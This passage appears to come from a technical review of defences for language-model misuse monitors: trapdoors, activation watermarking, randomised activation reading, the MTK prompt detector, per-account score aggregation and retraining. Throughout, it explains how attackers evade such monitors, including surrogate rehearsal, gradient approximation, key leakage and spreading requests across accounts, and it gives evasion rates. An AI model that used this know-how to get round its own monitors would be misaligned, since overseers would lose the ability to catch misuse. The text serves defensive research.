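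The largest difference is that trapdoors require only the detector and the training data to stay secret, so the attacker may have the classifier's weights, whereas AWM loses most of its protection if the fine-tuned weights leak. A trapdoor works best when the attacker searches the trapdoored model itself. In a test on traffic signs, the attacker removed the trapdoor from his copy and prepared images on the cleaned version, and the detector recognised only 7% of them. However, images from cleaned models fooled the deployed classifiers at most 6.7% of the time, and images prepared on the original models, before trapdoors were added, did so at most 3% of the time. Adding the trapdoors had changed the classifiers so much that attacks rarely carried over.

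AWM has no such help, because its training is designed to keep the model's answers the same. A jailbreak that works on the public base model will therefore often work on the watermarked one too, and only the detector can stop it.

A trapdoor for a language model would be harder to design. The planted phrase would have to look like a working jailbreak to an automated search, and the provider would have to ensure that the answers the phrase produced were useless. The trapdoor would catch few people who write jailbreaks by hand or copy them from the internet. It could still be a useful addition to AWM, because it needs no labels for new kinds of harm and would specifically target automated searches.

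After the paper was accepted, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini built attacks tailored to trapdoors. Shan and colleagues say these attacks "effectively break" the basic version.

### Reading a random part of the activations

Shan and colleagues partly restored the detector's resistance by having it compare only a random 5% of the activation values. The defender can change this selection at any time with little effort. On handwritten digits, it cut the success rate of an attacker who knew the trapdoor exactly from almost 90% to about 40%. They describe this result as preliminary, since they had little time to test it or to look for stronger attacks. The detector still catches ordinary attacks almost as well. On traffic signs, it caught more than 96% of altered images using about 900 values drawn at random from the later layers.

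A provider could add the same precaution to AWM as a second secret, which would matter mainly if the key direction leaked. For Qwen2.5-7B, 5% of an activation is 179 numbers. If the numbers are of similar size, using only 179 of them adds a random error of about 1/√179, or 0.075, to the cosine. A token with a full cosine of 0.4 would still stand out, but one with a cosine of 0.05 would be indistinguishable from noise. Trapdoors can probably tolerate this error because an attack that falls into one closely matches the signature. The error would do more harm to AWM, since many of its misses seem to come from weak marks.

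The provider would also have to use the same selection throughout a response. If it drew a new one for each token, the errors would largely cancel out. Over 200 tokens, the error in the average would shrink to about 0.075/√200, or 0.005, leaving the score almost equal to the full detector's. An attacker who could evade the full detector would then evade the randomised one too.

A provider could also randomise which layers the detector reads. Zhang and colleagues argue that a detector that reads one fixed layer lets an attacker hide the signs of harm in the others. With a probe on each of 28 layers, the provider could secretly choose three, which gives 3,276 possible combinations. An attacker who didn't know the choice would have to get past all 28 probes to be certain of success.

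But the provider could read all 28 layers with little extra computation, as Cunningham and colleagues did with their probe for Gemma. The attacker would then have to deal with every layer, and there would be no choice of layers to keep secret, although the provider may have to raise the threshold to limit false alarms. This agrees with the theorem that a suitable vote does at least as well as a random draw.

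### Making evasion hard for someone with a copy

A monitor that stayed reliable even when the attacker had a perfect copy of it would need no key to guard, rotate or disclose to auditors. Zhang and colleagues designed Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK) to be such a monitor. It checks the prompt before the model answers by tracking how the prompt's position among known prompts changes from layer to layer.

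MTK starts with a reference bank of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts. For each new prompt, it takes the activation of the last token in every layer and sorts the 1,600 reference prompts by their distance from it. It then averages the positions of the ten nearest harmless prompts in the sorted list. If the ten nearest prompts are all harmless, the average is 5.5. If 40 harmful prompts come first and ten harmless ones follow, the average is 45.5.

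This gives one number per layer. Harmless prompts tend to have low numbers in every layer. Jailbreaks usually start from a harmful request and add wording that persuades the model to comply, so they often sit among harmful prompts in some layers and among harmless ones in others. An isolation forest, a standard method for finding unusual data, learns the normal pattern from harmless prompts alone and flags prompts that depart from it. MTK therefore needs neither jailbreak examples nor changes to the model.

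To evade the detector, an attacker must keep a prompt close to harmless ones through all the layers while still getting a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this with an attacker who had full access to the model and the detector.

| | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that produced a harmful answer | 72% | 88% |
| Attacks that MTK flagged | 76% | 85% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 4% |
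| Attempts that were harmful and unflagged | 17% | 13% |
| The same, average of four other detectors | 60% | 88% |

Each of the four other detectors faced an attack tailored to it. MTK did much better than all of them, even though the attacker knew everything about MTK.

A determined attacker would probably do better than Zhang and colleagues did. Positions in a sorted list change in jumps, so they have no useful gradient, and their attack had to target a smooth approximation. Many defences for image classifiers looked strong because their gradients were unusable, then failed when someone found a better approximation. The researchers also tuned each attack to produce as many harmful answers as possible. A real attacker would tune it to produce harmful answers that escape detection, so the same attack might exceed the reported rates of 17% and 13%. A false-positive rate of 5% is also far too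 high for a busy service without a second stage.

At a threshold where it caught 95% of ordinary jailbreaks, MTK flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods. False alarms on such prompts particularly affect novelists and security researchers. A quarter of the harmless prompts in MTK's reference bank also sounded dangerous. Other detectors given similar examples to learn from raised fewer false alarms, but most also missed more attacks. One detector's true-positive rate dropped from 73% to 41%.

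Turning MTK into a keyed monitor by drawing its reference bank at random and keeping it secret would probably hide little from an attacker. Zhang and colleagues report that the detector stays robust when they change the source and size of the bank. This robustness is useful in a detector without a key, but it suggests that an attacker's own bank would give much the same results as the provider's.

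Running MTK next to AWM seems more promising. One monitor reads the prompt and the other reads the response. An attacker with a copy of MTK can test prompts against it, but the finished prompt still has to get past AWM, which he has never seen. If MTK missed 25% of such attacks, AWM missed 40%, and their errors were independent, both would miss 10%. The real share would be higher if some attacks tended to fool both, and the false alarms from the two monitors would add up. The provider would also have to recompute the reference bank's activations for each new AWM key, but the bank holds only 1,600 short prompts.

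### Adding up scores over many responses

All of these monitors score one input or response at a time, so a weak sign of misuse raises an alert only if that input or response crosses the threshold by itself. A provider can instead combine the scores of many responses from the same account, including those that raised no alert.

Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution, and harmful responses score one standard deviation higher on average. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a monitor that judges each response separately misses 91% of the harmful ones. If the provider averages 25 responses from each account, the standard deviation falls to a fifth, so accounts with only harmful responses score five of these smaller standard deviations above harmless accounts on average. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of harmless accounts then misses fewer than 1% of the harmful ones.

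Most people who misuse a model also use it for ordinary purposes, which weakens the effect. If a share f of an account's n responses is harmful and each scores d standard deviations higher than a harmless one, the account stands out by

f · d · √n

standard deviations. With five harmful responses out of 25, this is 0.2 × 1 × 5 = 1, and the provider is back to missing 91%. It would need about 325 responses from the same account to cut the misses to 10%. The formula also assumes that harmless scores vary independently, which is unlikely for users such as crime writers.

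For AWM, the benefit of adding up an account's scores depends on why the detector misses responses. If Aremu and colleagues are right that most missed responses are weakly marked, the combined scores should catch many accounts that single alerts would overlook. But if a disguise lowers the score to the average for harmless responses under the deployed key, collecting more responses will not help, although a new key might.

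Combined scores also protect the key. If the provider acts only on the total for 25 responses, an attacker learns at most one bit from them, compared with up to 25 bits from individual verdicts. But as with silent logging, the user has already read the responses by the time the total crosses the threshold.

An attacker can respond by spreading requests over many accounts. The provider then has to group traffic by, for example, payment details, network address or similarity between prompts. A campaign that sends one request from each of 300 accounts does not stand out in any single account's total, but it may show up in a group of similar prompts. Grouping needs no key and works with any detector that produces a score.

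### Retraining on what the monitor catches

A provider can also label the attacks it discovers and keep retraining its monitor on them. Fitting a linear probe takes minutes. If the new examples stay private, they also make the probe somewhat harder to copy, because an outsider's training data will lack them.

An attacker can rehearse on an exact copy of a monitor that has no secret. The resulting attacks raise no alerts, so the defender cannot use them to retrain the monitor. If the detector has a key, some rehearsed attacks will still trigger it, and the defender can retrain on those. In the test with four AWM surrogates, ten of 16 rehearsed attacks triggered the deployed detector.

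Retraining may catch responses that escape under every key, which rotating the key cannot do. With AWM, the provider can add new examples and change the key in the same fine-tuning run, so the new model needs only one round of calibration and quality checks. But if detection then changes, the provider won't know whether the key or the data was responsible unless it also trains a model with the new data and the old key.

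New training can also create new weaknesses, as in the example by Pinot and colleagues. The provider should therefore keep all known attacks in a permanent test set and run them all against each new version.

The labels need as much care as the examples. If the provider treats every unflagged response as harmless, the harmful responses that the monitor missed enter the training data labelled as harmless, and the next version learns to miss them more reliably. People have to label at least some unflagged responses, and it is better to choose these from accounts with unusually high combined scores than at random.
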